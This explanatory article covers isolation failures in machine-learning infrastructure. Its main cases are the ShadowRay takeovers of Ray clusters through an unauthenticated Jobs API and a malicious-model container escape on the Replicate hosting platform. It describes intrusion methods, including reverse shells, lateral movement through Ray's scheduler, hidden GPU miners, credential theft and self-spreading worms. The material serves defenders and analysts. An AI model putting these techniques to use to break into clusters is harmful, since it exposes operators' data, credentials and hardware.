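# Isolation failures in machine-learning infrastructure and model-hosting platforms

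## What keeps users and outsiders apart in machine-learning infrastructure?

Machine-learning infrastructure is the servers, schedulers and storage systems that people use to train and run models. Most of it exists to run code on request. A researcher sends a training script to a cluster (a group of machines that work as one), or a customer uploads a model to a hosting company, and a machine there runs it. Isolation means the barriers that keep this code, and whoever sent it, away from everything else within reach, such as other customers' data or the cloud account billed for the hardware.

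One example is a training cluster that runs Ray, an open-source framework for spreading Python programs over many machines. Users submit work through control interfaces, which in Ray include a web dashboard and a Jobs API. Ray's *Security* documentation states that anyone who can reach the network ports of these services can run any code on the cluster. Running code of one's choice on someone else's machine over a network is called remote code execution, and it usually takes an attacker some ingenuity, but Ray provides it as an ordinary function. According to its developers, Ray does not distinguish between a tuning experiment and the installation of a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's control of a machine.

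The other case is a hosting platform that runs any model it receives. Replicate, for example, has an inference service that runs the models customers upload and returns their outputs. In a 2025 talk at the Black Hat conference, Ben-Sasson and Riancho, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz, described an attack on Replicate. They uploaded a malicious model, broke out onto the underlying machine and found the password to a queue that carried other customers' prompts and predictions. Each customer of a shared platform is called a tenant, and when one tenant reads or changes what belongs to another, it is called cross-tenant access.

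### One request, from the user to the cloud account

When a data scientist submits a training job to a shared cluster, two settings determine whether the request reaches the server. The first is which of the machine's network interfaces the server program binds to. A server bound only to the local interface, "localhost", accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, while one bound to all interfaces accepts them from any machine that can send it a packet. The second is the firewall in front of the server, which passes or drops packets according to their address and port. A server is exposed, meaning reachable from the internet, if it binds to all interfaces on a machine with a public address and a permissive firewall. An exposed server is vulnerable only if it is also open to attack, and compromised only once somebody has taken it over. People often mistake counts of exposed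 servers for counts of compromised ones, and the difference can be large.

A request that reaches the control interface should go through two checks: authentication, which establishes who is making the request, typically through a password or secret token, and authorization, which determines what that party may do. Ray has had built-in token authentication only since version 2.52.0, and its developers present the token as an extra layer of protection on top of a closed network. Ray still has little authorization. It has no access controls for developers who share a cluster and does not try to isolate one job from another. Anyone who needs that separation has to run separate clusters.

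Next, a scheduler picks a machine for the job. On many platforms the scheduler is part of Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers across a cluster. Kubernetes has a control plane, which takes instructions and keeps records, and a data plane of worker machines, called nodes. Authorization is again the barrier at this step. Administrators write roles, which are lists of permitted actions, and bind them to people or programs, usually within a namespace, a named partition of the cluster's records. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* ranks authorization as the most important type of isolation in the control plane, because a tenant who can edit other tenants' records can also disable the other policies that protect them. For Ray on Kubernetes, Google Cloud recommends one Ray cluster per namespace, with an account that has only the privileges the work needs.

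The job runs in a container. The developer packs the program and its libraries into an image, and the node starts a copy. The image leaves out the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that the host machine's kernel does that work for every container on it. Linux namespaces, a kernel feature unrelated to Kubernetes namespaces, make a container seem like a separate machine. Each one gives a group of processes what looks like their own copy of a global resource. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including those for process numbers, mounted file systems, network devices and user identities. Control groups, a separate mechanism, limit how much processor time and memory the processes may use.

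A container is a process with a restricted view of the system, and the restriction is only as good as the kernel and the tools that set it up. Breaking out of a container to the host is called a container escape. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own kernel and relies on hardware support to separate it from its neighbours. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, the layer that runs the virtual machines. Products such as gVisor provide an intermediate barrier by putting a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. Kubernetes recommends one of these two kinds of sandbox for untrusted code, and a stranger's model is untrusted code.

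GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning, make containers harder to isolate. A container that uses a GPU needs driver files from the host. On NVIDIA hardware, a helper program called the NVIDIA Container Toolkit mounts those files into the container, which adds more privileged software at the boundary between container and host. Ben-Sasson and Riancho found their escape in this toolkit and concluded that containers should never be the only barrier.

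Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers on the same node. According to Kubernetes' *Pods*, the containers in a pod share an IP address, a set of ports and, if the operator chooses, storage. A helper service that binds to localhost is open to every other container in its pod, because they are all the same machine for networking purposes. If one container runs a customer's model and another runs the platform's own software, binding a platform service to localhost does not protect it from the customer.

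By default, every pod in a Kubernetes cluster can communicate with every other pod, without encryption, until an administrator writes network policies that forbid it. These policies take effect only if the cluster's networking plug-in supports them, so even a correctly written policy may not block any traffic.

An attacker who escapes a container lands on the node that runs it. *Tenant Isolation*, AWS's advice to customers of its Kubernetes service, says the attacker can then take all the secrets, configuration and storage volumes mounted on that node. The attacker can also impersonate the kubelet, the agent that manages the node for the control plane, and use its permissions to reach workloads on other nodes, which is called lateral movement. Giving each tenant its own nodes limits what an attacker can take from the first node but does not rule out lateral movement, because all tenants still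 share the control plane.

AWS says the whole cluster is the only strong security boundary in Kubernetes. The Kubernetes project's documentation treats isolation as a spectrum, with separate clusters, perhaps on separate hardware, at the strongest end. The disagreement is mostly about cost. Separate clusters for each tenant take longer to create and waste capacity, because an idle machine in one cluster cannot take on work from another. Idle machines with GPUs are very expensive, which gives the platforms that most need to separate their tenants the strongest incentive to put them on shared machines.

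The last step is the cloud account. A node is commonly a rented virtual machine with its own identity in that account. Programs on the node get temporary credentials for this identity from the instance metadata service, an address reachable only from inside the machine. Developers therefore do not have to store long-lived keys in their code, but a stranger's job on the node may also be able to request the credentials, and so may an outsider who tricks a web application there into relaying a request.

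Amazon introduced a second version of the service in 2019 to stop the relayed requests. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that a program must now first fetch a session token, using a type of request that misconfigured proxies rarely forward. By default, the packet carrying the token may travel only one network hop, so it expires on its way out of the machine. The limit can also shut out containers that have their own network, because they are one hop further away. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, Amazon Linux 2023 requires the newer version but allows two hops so that containers can use the service. The higher limit gives up what could have been a barrier between a tenant's container and the node's credentials, so protection then depends on how much the operator allows the node's identity to do.

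### Two ways the separation fails

In the Ray case, an outsider reaches a control interface that requires no credentials and submits a job. The system schedules the job and starts the container as normal, giving the intruder the same access a legitimate user's job would have. Strong containers can only limit the damage. The ShadowRay campaigns, in which attackers took over Ray clusters on the internet, followed this pattern.

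In the Replicate case, authentication worked. The attacker was a customer with an account, and the service was to run customers' code. Cross-tenant access happens after login, when that code reaches something the tenants share, such as a kernel, a pod's network, a queue or a store of images, so a login page does not prevent it. Model files can also carry code. A file in pickle, a Python format long used for model weights, can contain hidden instructions that run when a program loads it, so a platform that accepts models in such a format is accepting programs.

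### Four kinds of cause

Isolation failures differ in where the barrier failed, why it failed, and who was responsible for preventing the failure. LeMay, Scarfone and Mell (2012), in *The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, divide vulnerabilities into software flaws, security configuration issues and misuse of software features. Here, configuration issues need to be divided further into settings that an operator got wrong and settings that were wrong by default.

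A *software flaw* is an unintended error in a program's design or code. It benefits no one, and the remedy is a corrected version. A *misconfiguration* is a setting or firewall rule that weakens security and that the operator chose or wrote although a safer choice was available. An *insecure default* is an unsafe setting that the developer shipped and meant the installer to change. According to *CWE-1188*, an entry in MITRE's public list of weakness types, developers usually ship such defaults because they want the product to be open and easy to use out of the box, and they assume that an administrator will tighten the settings later. Administrators often leave the defaults in place.

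A *design decision* is the hardest of the four to judge. It corresponds to what LeMay and colleagues call feature misuse, in which a useful feature depends on the designer's assumption about whom the software can trust, and somebody violates that assumption. The assumption may be explicit, as when a designer knows of a weakness and relies on a separate control to cover it. Ray fits this description closely, because its developers state that it is for trusted code on a controlled network and that isolation has to come from outside Ray.

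Incidents often have more than one cause. If an operator exposes a Ray dashboard without authentication to the public internet, the missing login is a design decision and the open firewall is a misconfiguration, so Ray's developers and the operator can each blame the other. Before version 2.52.0, Ray had no built-in token check for the operator to turn on, so the operator could make mistakes mainly in configuring the network.

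The agencies that maintain the vocabulary have not settled it either. NIST's glossary entry for *misconfiguration* notes that NIST generally counts configuration issues as vulnerabilities, but that one of its programmes reserves "vulnerability" for software flaws. MITRE's *CWE CATEGORY* entry on configuration forbids analysts to classify a real vulnerability as "configuration" and requires them instead to name the insecure behaviour that the setting produces, such as missing access control. Any statistic on how many breaches come from misconfiguration therefore depends heavily on which convention its compilers followed.

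### CVE entries and severity scores

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, identified by a year and a number. The CVE Program authorizes organizations to assign these identifiers, and many of them make the affected products. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) state that these organizations should count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but may decline to do so when a default is well documented and widely known. They should not count a well-documented change made by an authorized user. An operator's misconfiguration therefore usually does not appear in the catalogue, so a tally of CVEs overstates the share of isolation failures caused by software flaws. An entry can be tagged "disputed" when a party denies that the issue is a vulnerability.

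Most entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scores only rank severity, so a 10 is worse than a 5 but not twice as bad, and LeMay and colleagues caution that gaps of less than half a point are not meant to be significant. CVSS was originally designed for software flaws, and NIST devised separate scales for configuration issues and feature misuse, so a CVSS score doesn't quite fit a design decision. The score also may not come from an outside party. In 2026 NIST, which runs the US vulnerability database, stopped routinely issuing its own score where the assigning organization had already supplied one, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

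### What attackers find there

GPUs are expensive and scarce, and an intruder can put them to use immediately, for instance to mine cryptocurrency, without knowing anything about the victim's business. Credentials may be worth more. Training jobs read data from cloud storage and write results back, so the machines that run them hold credentials for that storage, and often for code repositories and outside services as well. Intruders can also target the models, which may have cost a great deal to train, and the private data used to train them. Ben-Sasson and Riancho reported that an attacker on the hosting platforms could reach customers' source code, secrets and models, as well as users' prompts. They also reported that an intruder on a shared queue could alter the predictions that other customers received.

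## How did attackers take over Ray clusters?

A Ray cluster has one head node and any number of worker nodes. A node can be a whole machine or a Kubernetes pod. The workers do most of the computing. The head node tracks which nodes are alive and how many processors and GPUs each has free. It also runs the dashboard, a web page on port 8265 where users can watch their jobs and read the output. Researchers rarely have to think about any of this. They write ordinary Python functions and mark some of them as remote, and Ray sends each remote call to a node with room for it and brings back the result.

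The Jobs API shares port 8265 with the dashboard. A user sends it a short web request whose main field is a terminal command. The command usually starts a Python script, but it can be any command. Ray runs it as a new process, by default on the head node, with the same system permissions as Ray itself, and returns an identifier that the user needs to fetch the output. The process can then call Ray's library to have the scheduler place more work on the other nodes. Anyone who can get one request accepted on port 8265 can therefore run code on the head node, read its output and then run code on the workers.

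Much of the public evidence about attacks on this API comes from Oligo Security, an Israeli company that sells runtime security software, which monitors programs as they run. *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, which Oligo published in March 2024, also explains how dashboards ended up on the internet. Many GitHub templates for setting up Ray in the cloud bind the dashboard to all network interfaces and forward its port. According to Oligo, Ray's own Kubernetes deployment guide also encouraged users to expose the dashboard. The industry experts Oligo consulted did not know the dashboard contained a Jobs API. Operators who think port 8265 only provides charts and logs have little reason to secure it as strictly as an administrator's login.

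In *InferD*, a paper on decoy servers, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) find that other AI software also relies on a trusted network, as Ray does. They regard exposure as the predictable result of this reliance.

### The first campaign

In late 2023 the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray to its developer, Anyscale. Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1. It disputed the fifth, the open Jobs API, arguing that Ray belongs on a closed network. The CVE catalogue lists the fifth as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), an alert from a company that sells internet scan data, dates the CVE's publication to 28 November 2023. Four months later Oligo reported that attackers were using the API to take over clusters, and named the flaw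 ShadowRay.

The attackers first submitted a small job to find out which addresses would run their commands. The job looked up a domain name through Interactsh, a free service that security testers use, and the lookup showed the attackers that the job had run and on which machine. They then installed cryptocurrency miners and opened reverse shells. In a reverse shell, the victim's machine connects out to the attacker and accepts commands over that connection, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it. On one machine the attackers also tried to gain administrator rights with a standard Linux tool, but it was not installed. On many clusters they already had those rights, because Ray ran as root, the Linux account with full privileges.

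The first miner that Oligo noticed was installed on a cluster on 21 February 2024. Its researchers looked up the miner's server in public scanning records and found that it had been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023. Oligo's claim that the attacks lasted seven months and began before the flaw was public rests on that September date. The evidence is thin, because it shows that a server the attackers later used was running in September, not that a Ray cluster was connected to it. Oligo writes here that the breach "might have started" before disclosure, but elsewhere it states the seven months as a fact. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, also dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024, but every line of it cites Oligo, so it is not independent evidence.

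Oligo's evidence for what happened on the clusters is much better, partly because the dashboard keeps a history of jobs. In that history the researchers saw that attackers had repeatedly printed the file in which Linux stores password hashes, which are scrambled versions of users' passwords. The rest of Oligo's list consists of what lay on the machines:

- passwords for production databases
- private SSH keys, which open logins to other machines
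- tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack
- access to accounts at AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and Lambda Labs, and to Kubernetes control interfaces

An attacker could use a Stripe token to drain a company's payment account, or a Hugging Face token to replace the company's published models and so reach anyone who downloads them. An intruder who runs code as root can copy all these secrets in seconds, so the owner would be wise to treat them all as stolen. However, Oligo describes no case in which an attacker used a token.

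Press reports often repeated that the affected machines were worth almost a billion dollars. Oligo based this figure on the clusters it had observed over a few weeks and the price of renting such machines. At AWS's on-demand prices, a top GPU machine could cost $858,480 a year, so a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 of them for a year. That number is not absurd for hundreds of clusters with many nodes each, although few of the clusters can have consisted only of the most expensive hardware. Oligo described the figure as the estimated worth of machines and computing power that "might have been compromised". It does not measure what the victims lost or what the attackers earned. The only hint of the attackers' earnings is that their account ranked 148th out of 3,216 at one mining pool, where miners combine their computing power and share the proceeds.

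### The second campaign

In early November 2025, Oligo's researchers found open Ray clusters under attack again. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) attributes the new attacks to different people, the most prominent of whom used the name IronErn440, and suggests that the operation could have been running since September 2024. The attackers got in the same way as before, by submitting jobs to dashboards that required no credentials. Some used demonstration code for the original flaw that they had found online.

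After getting in, the attackers took more elaborate steps that relied heavily on Ray's ordinary functions. When a job failed, for example because it lacked permission to write a file, Ray recorded the full error message in the job's log. The attackers could read the log through the same dashboard, correct their script and submit it again.

The attackers used Ray's scheduler to spread through a cluster. Ray lets a programmer pin a task to a particular node, which is useful when the task needs data or hardware that only that node has. The attackers' script got a list of all live nodes from Ray and then pinned a copy of the malware installer to each one. They didn't need another flaw or a stolen password for this lateral movement, and to an administrator watching the network, it would have looked like Ray distributing work normally.

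Another script queried Ray for the cluster's processor and GPU counts and requested 60% of them for mining. Lumelsky and Elbaz interpret this as a way to avoid notice, since it left capacity for the owner's jobs. But the 60% seems to have been a share of the whole cluster rather than of each machine. On one cluster of more than a thousand nodes, which would cost $3 million to $4 million a year to rent, the miners ran about 60% of the cluster at full load, which anyone who looked at the individual machines would have noticed.

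The mining on GPUs was harder to see. On one machine, the researchers found almost 24 gigabytes of GPU memory in use while Ray's dashboard showed zero GPU utilization. The miner ran as a separate process that Ray had not assigned to the GPU, so Ray did not count it. The attackers also gave their programs names that resembled parts of the Linux kernel or a filter for network lookups, and encrypted the mining traffic so that it looked like web browsing. They were particularly interested in NVIDIA's A100, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent.

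Several groups competed for the same clusters. IronErn440's scripts killed processes with the names of known mining programs, blocked the addresses of rival mining pools and changed firewall rules to keep other intruders out. They also killed any process that used more than a quarter of the processor, except their own miner. Training jobs use far more than that, and Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the competing groups often terminated legitimate work. This is hard to reconcile with a campaign built around stealth, because an owner might overlook a slower cluster but is likely to investigate when a training run is killed.

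Besides mining cryptocurrency, the attackers copied MySQL database credentials with full administrator rights from a running job's settings. One server had an attached network drive holding 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, which Lumelsky and Elbaz describe as everything the company had done in the past few years. The attackers also ran a tool that overloads websites with half-finished connections. They aimed it at a port that mining pools commonly use, so the targets may have been competitors. They also used captured clusters to search for more open dashboards, and each new victim joined the search. This makes the malware a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without anyone directing each step.

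Lumelsky and Elbaz conclude that a language model wrote many of the scripts. The code contained long explanatory comments and pointless status messages, and one comment read like a reply to an instruction to suppress warnings. The conclusion is plausible, although a human who writes tidy code could leave some of the same signs. Attackers did not need a language model to submit a job to an open Ray cluster, which was already easy, but a model could speed up the work of adapting scripts after each failure.

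The attackers kept their scripts on GitLab, a site where programmers store and share code, and the infected machines fetched the latest version every 15 minutes. This let the attackers update their malware everywhere at once, but it also let Oligo's researchers read each change as it was made. GitLab removed the account on 5 November 2025 after Oligo reported it. By 10 November the attackers were using GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, and the attackers opened another within two hours. Removing the accounts did not secure the clusters, which stayed open until their owners closed them.

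### Attacks since December 2025

Later attackers have mostly treated Ray as one target among several. *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape* (Morag, 2026), a report for the threat-intelligence company Flare, describes a worm that a criminal group called TeamPCP released in December 2025. The worm scanned large blocks of cloud providers' addresses for Ray dashboards and for the control interfaces of Docker, a widely used program for running containers. When it found a Ray dashboard that accepted work, it submitted a job that installed the group's tools. Morag counted 185 servers compromised in the attacks on Docker, but this figure doesn't measure how many Ray clusters the group took.

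A control server links these attacks to the earlier campaign. It turned up on 182 of those 185 machines, and Lumelsky and Elbaz had listed it in November as a source of malware downloads. Criminals share and resell servers, so this does not prove that the groups were the same, but it does suggest that somebody close to TeamPCP was attacking Ray before the group became known. Morag found other signs that the group's members had been active earlier. In Morag's judgement, the group invented almost nothing. It automated well-known attacks on interfaces that people had left open, and its mining did not appear to bring in much money.

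GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, records exploitation of the Jobs API on 25 December 2025, around when TeamPCP's activity peaked. The record comes from the Shadowserver project's honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers. It does not depend on Oligo, but a hit on a decoy shows only that someone attempted an attack.

On 28 April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne found another worm, which begins by deleting TeamPCP's tools from the machine it has entered. According to SentinelLABS's *PCPJack*, the worm attacks Ray by looking for port 8265 and submitting a Python job that collects credentials and downloads a copy of the worm. When one address answers, the worm tries all 256 addresses in the same block. It also searches each victim's internal network, so it can reach a Ray cluster with no internet connection if it has already infected another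 machine on the same network.

PCPJack does not mine cryptocurrency, which SentinelLABS considers unusual for malware of this type. It steals passwords, SSH keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallet keys, probably for fraud, spam or resale. A small, forgotten test cluster can therefore be as valuable to a credential thief as the large GPU clusters that miners want, provided it holds a key to the company's cloud account.

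In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were also exploiting a separate flaw, which lets them reach Ray through a developer's web browser (SC Media, *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution*, 2026). Shodan's *CVE-2023-48022* still gives the original flaw a score of 0.918 in a system that estimates how likely attackers are to try a given flaw within the next 30 days.

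### How many Ray servers were exposed?

In its alert of 28 March 2024, Censys counted 315 hosts with an exposed Ray dashboard. The same month, Oligo Security reported thousands of exposed servers that attackers had already compromised. In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of exposed servers at more than 230,000 in one passage and more than 200,000 in another. The way such counts are made helps explain why these figures cannot all describe the same thing.

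A scanning company sends a request to selected ports at a very large number of internet addresses and stores the replies. To count a product, someone searches the stored replies for a fingerprint, such as a page title, a line the server sends with every page, or a port number. Hou, Han and colleagues counted 15 kinds of AI software this way in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025). They checked a sample of the results by hand to remove false matches, since anything that matches the fingerprint is otherwise counted as the product.

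The charts in *ShadowRay 2.0* come from Shodan, a search engine for machines that answer on the internet, and its entries don't match machines one for one. Shodan stores one entry for each service port at each address, according to *Characterising attacks targeting low-cost routers* (2020). At that time it took about two weeks to cover all of IPv4, the older and more common address system. A machine that answers on two ports produces two entries, and a cloud machine that changes its address within the two weeks may appear twice. But a cluster with a thousand workers behind one dashboard may produce only one entry.

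This partly reconciles the figures from March 2024. Oligo referred to thousands of servers in its headline, but reported in the text that its researchers had found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many nodes. Hundreds of clusters fit quite well with the 315 dashboards that Censys could see, and the thousands would then include the workers behind them. However, Oligo calls the thousands "publicly exposed", and workers often are not. Censys also found a login page on 77% of the hosts it counted. Ray had no login page at the time, so these pages must have belonged to something else on the host, in some cases perhaps a proxy that protected the dashboard. If so, fewer than 315 dashboards were open to attack.

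The figure of more than 200,000 is much harder to accept. Lumelsky and Elbaz note that some of the servers are honeypots and that they had confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or compromised, but they do not say how large a portion. Their account of the growth is also inconsistent. One caption gives a tenfold increase, which would mean about 20,000 servers at the start, but the text gives a starting figure of a few thousand.

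Honeypots could explain a large part of the number. Security companies set up decoys for a flaw once it becomes famous, and some decoys return the fingerprints of many products at once to attract every kind of attacker. Hammouchi and Lenzini, who built a decoy for AI services, point out that it only needs to show the fingerprint of a default installation that is open to the network. A search by fingerprint will then count it as real. VulnCheck's *too many honeypots* looked at Confluence, a program for sharing documents within a company, and found that only about 4,000 of some 240,000 apparent servers on the internet were real. Counts of the honeypots themselves can also be unreliable. The SANS Internet Storm Center reported that the addresses Shodan classed as honeypots in one Chinese network rose from about 600 to more than 7.5 million between March and April of one year. That is too many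 for people to have installed in a month, so something about the network or the scan must have changed.

No other count of Ray dashboards with a documented method comes near 200,000, but there are two partial checks. In April 2025, Hou and colleagues found 365 hosts running Ray Serve, the part of Ray that makes trained models available to users. This can't replace a count of dashboards, because Ray Serve uses a different port and not every cluster runs it. The same survey found 155,423 servers running Ollama, a program popular with hobbyists for running language models at home. If the November figure were right, exposed Ray servers would have outnumbered Ollama servers by a wide margin, which is hard to believe because Ray is meant for clusters.

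The other check comes from Censys. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports that the company found about 183,000 addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools in October 2025, and more than 294,000 in 2026. If Ray is among the 43, Oligo's figure for Ray alone exceeds Censys's October total for all of them, from a month earlier. An anonymous blogger, hacker_might, claimed to have found more than 184,000 open Ray dashboards, but the claim deserves little weight because the blogger agreed with a commenter that the post read as if AI had written it.

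There were probably hundreds of real exposed Ray dashboards in early 2024 and more by late 2025, perhaps many more, but far fewer than 200,000. A better estimate would require separating the decoys from the real clusters, as VulnCheck did for Confluence.

Oligo has a commercial interest in high estimates. It ends its 2025 report with an invitation to book a product demonstration, and it stresses in both of its reports that competitors' code-scanning tools cannot detect such attacks. This is a reason to be careful with its estimates, but not to dismiss its account of the attacks. GitLab and GitHub closed the accounts that Oligo reported, and two other security companies have since analyzed malware that attacks Ray in the same way. Those two companies also sell security products, but they gain nothing from confirming a competitor's findings.

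Some of the exaggeration happened after publication. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that many of the *exposed* servers belonged to startups, research laboratories and AI environments in the cloud. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* says that many servers of such organizations "have been compromised", and it presents September 2024 as the definite start of the campaign rather than a possible one. An advisory by the security company Hive Pro says that the campaign exploited the flaw to compromise over 200,000 servers. None of these claims is supported by the report it relies on. Similar exaggeration appears in academic writing, where Hammouchi and Lenzini cite the survey that found 320,102 exposed AI services of all kinds and then write that attackers exploited Ray "at this scale".

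The press had less to correct in 2024 because Oligo's own headline already used the word "compromised". The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* repeated the claim about thousands of servers and attributed it to Oligo, as did Censys in the alert that gave its own count of 315. Lumelsky and Elbaz give no total for clusters taken over in 2025. The best available figure for actual takeovers is still the "hundreds of compromised clusters" from March 2024, which rests on one company's observations.

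## Was Ray's missing authentication a bug?

Several researchers noticed Ray's open Jobs API in 2023, but not all of them considered it a vulnerability. On 28 August, Bishop Fox (2023) reported three problems to Anyscale: the missing authentication, a flaw that let outsiders relay web requests through the dashboard, and another that let them read files on the server. Bishop Fox used the relaying flaw to fetch a cluster's AWS credentials from the instance metadata service. Protect AI, which runs huntr, a platform for reporting flaws in AI software, had already received reports of the relaying and file-reading flaws. The researcher Bryce Bearchell also sent huntr two reports about the missing authentication, but huntr closed them because Anyscale regarded the behaviour as intended. Protect AI published a ready-made attack that used the open API, but it did not list the missing authentication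 as a vulnerability.

By the end of November the CVE catalogue had five new entries for Ray, including Bishop Fox's three. Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in Ray* (2024) describes the fourth, a flaw that let outsiders insert operating-system commands into a request to the dashboard. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-516* (2026), an entry in Google's database of flaws in open-source software, describes the fifth, a second way to read the server's files. Anyscale fixed four of the five by Ray 2.8.1, which piwheels' *ray*, a list of Ray's releases, dates to 1 December 2023. It left the missing authentication, CVE-2023-48022, unchanged.

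### Anyscale's argument

Anyscale gave its reasons in *Update on Ray CVEs*, posted on 30 November 2023. It argues that Ray is meant to run whatever code its users submit, and that the security boundary lies outside the cluster. On this view, operators must keep untrusted machines away from the cluster, so anyone who can send the dashboard a request is already entitled to run code. Anyscale concludes that the missing authentication is "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". According to the CVE entry, the company considers the report irrelevant because Ray's documentation limits Ray to a strictly controlled network.

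Anyscale's position is consistent, because it did not call the four flaws it fixed vulnerabilities either. An outsider who could slip a command into a dashboard request could also have submitted that command as a job, so the flaw gave the outsider no new abilities. The same is true of the file-reading and relaying flaws, because a job can read files and request credentials. For anyone who accepts Anyscale's security boundary, four of the reports described coding errors with no effect on security, and the fifth, on missing authentication, described a design choice.

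Nobody in the dispute denied that Ray exists to run submitted code, but that doesn't mean it should run code for anyone who asks. An SSH server also exists to run remote commands, and it requires a key or password first. Jupyter, a notebook server that runs any code its users type, requires a token by default. Anyscale noted in a March 2024 post, *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, that its own hosted clusters had authentication too. The company could fairly reply that a hosted service needs a login because it faces the internet, while a cluster on a closed network doesn't. But that reply depends entirely on where the network boundary is, not on Ray's purpose.

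Ray's security page makes "platform providers" responsible for the network and leaves developers to decide which applications need separating. That division makes sense in a large company, but in a small laboratory one researcher may have both responsibilities without knowing about either. The documentation was also less clear than Anyscale's argument requires. According to Bishop Fox, Anyscale updated it after the disclosure to warn about exposing Ray, so people who had set up clusters earlier had less guidance. And if Oligo Security is right that Ray's Kubernetes guide encouraged users to open the dashboard to every network interface, an operator who followed that guide could come closer to breaking a rule elsewhere in the documentation.

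The last step, that use against the documented conditions does not show a defect, depends on how foreseeable that use is. A maker can reasonably expect customers to read a warning, but it has less reason to rely on the warning once it knows that many have missed it. In November 2023 Anyscale was dealing with a risk researchers had described. By March 2024 Oligo had told the company that attackers were taking over clusters, and Anyscale could no longer treat exposure as a rare mistake.

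A discovery in 2025 also weakened the argument. Researchers found that a malicious web page could use a developer's browser to reach a Ray dashboard on the same laptop, so a developer could keep Ray off the network entirely and still be open to attack. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-520* (2026), the advisory on this flaw, blames the Ray team's "longstanding decision" not to authenticate critical parts of the API.

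Anyscale also left authentication out because it feared that users would trust it too much and neglect network security, making the login only a "facade of security". People do sometimes behave this way, and a login on a badly secured network can fail. But the attackers in both ShadowRay campaigns got in by submitting jobs to dashboards that required no authentication. Requiring even a simple token would have blocked those requests, even if the operator had misconfigured the firewall.

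Anyscale's position was always less firm than its critics sometimes suggest. In the same November 2023 post, it acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release, as one layer of defence among several. According to Oligo, Anyscale also saw the missing check as technical debt, or postponed work, and delayed adding it partly for fear of breaking existing clusters. This explanation is more ordinary than the one about security boundaries, and quite believable, because every program that connects to a cluster would need the new credential.

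### Does the dashboard listen to the whole network by default?

Oligo wrote that Ray's dashboard "always binds on 0.0.0.0", meaning all of a machine's network interfaces. If that were true of Ray in general, every new cluster would accept jobs from its whole network as soon as it started, and Anyscale could hardly blame operators.

By default, Ray's dashboard listens only on localhost, and someone has to change a setting to expose it more widely. Anyscale's advice to operators makes sense only if that is the default. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) tells them to search their configuration files, container images and deployment templates for the setting that opens the dashboard to all interfaces, and to question it wherever it is not required. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), an advisory on a different flaw in the dashboard, also gives this setting as an example of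 how a dashboard becomes reachable.

Oligo's sentence is about the GitHub templates for cloud deployment, and it may well be right about them. Oligo made a similar point about KubeRay, the tool that runs Ray clusters on Kubernetes. KubeRay has a technical reason to make the dashboard listen beyond its own pod, because programs in other pods could not otherwise connect to it. A firewall may still keep outsiders away, but an operator who copied a template may not have known that the firewall was the only remaining protection.

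Anyscale can reasonably call the exposed clusters misconfigured, but Oligo also has a point that operators did not really choose the configuration. Many inherited it from a template, in some cases from Ray's own guides.

An operator who knew only about the dashboard could close it and still leave Ray open to attack through other ports. Bishop Fox ran code without credentials through Ray Client, a service on port 10001 that lets a program on a researcher's laptop use a remote cluster. Bearchell found a further variant in another Ray API, on port 52365.

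### What the "disputed" tag did

The CVE Program adds the "disputed" tag when somebody contests an entry's accuracy or completeness, or whether the problem is a security flaw at all. The program takes no position on who is right, and the entry keeps its number and score. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, shows the tag next to the CVE number and gives Anyscale's objection in the description. OSV's *CVE-2023-48023* (2023) includes the same objection in its description of the relaying flaw, although Anyscale fixed that flaw.

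The "disputed" tag does not mean that a vulnerability poses no risk or has no patch, though press reports gave it that meaning. VentureBeat's *ShadowRay vulnerability on Ray framework exposes thousands of AI workloads, compute power* said, in words close to Oligo's own, that a disputed vulnerability "is not considered a risk and has no patch". Bishop Fox, however, considered the flaw a critical risk, and the patch was missing because Anyscale had decided not to write one yet.

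Because of the "disputed" tag, security scanners could miss the flaw. A common kind of scanner lists the open-source packages in a company's software, looks each one up in databases of known flaws and raises an alert when a package and version match. Oligo reported that many scanners ignore disputed entries. When Oligo checked in March 2024, Google's OSV database did not contain the flaw at all. A company could therefore scan its software every day, get a clean result and still be running an open Ray cluster.

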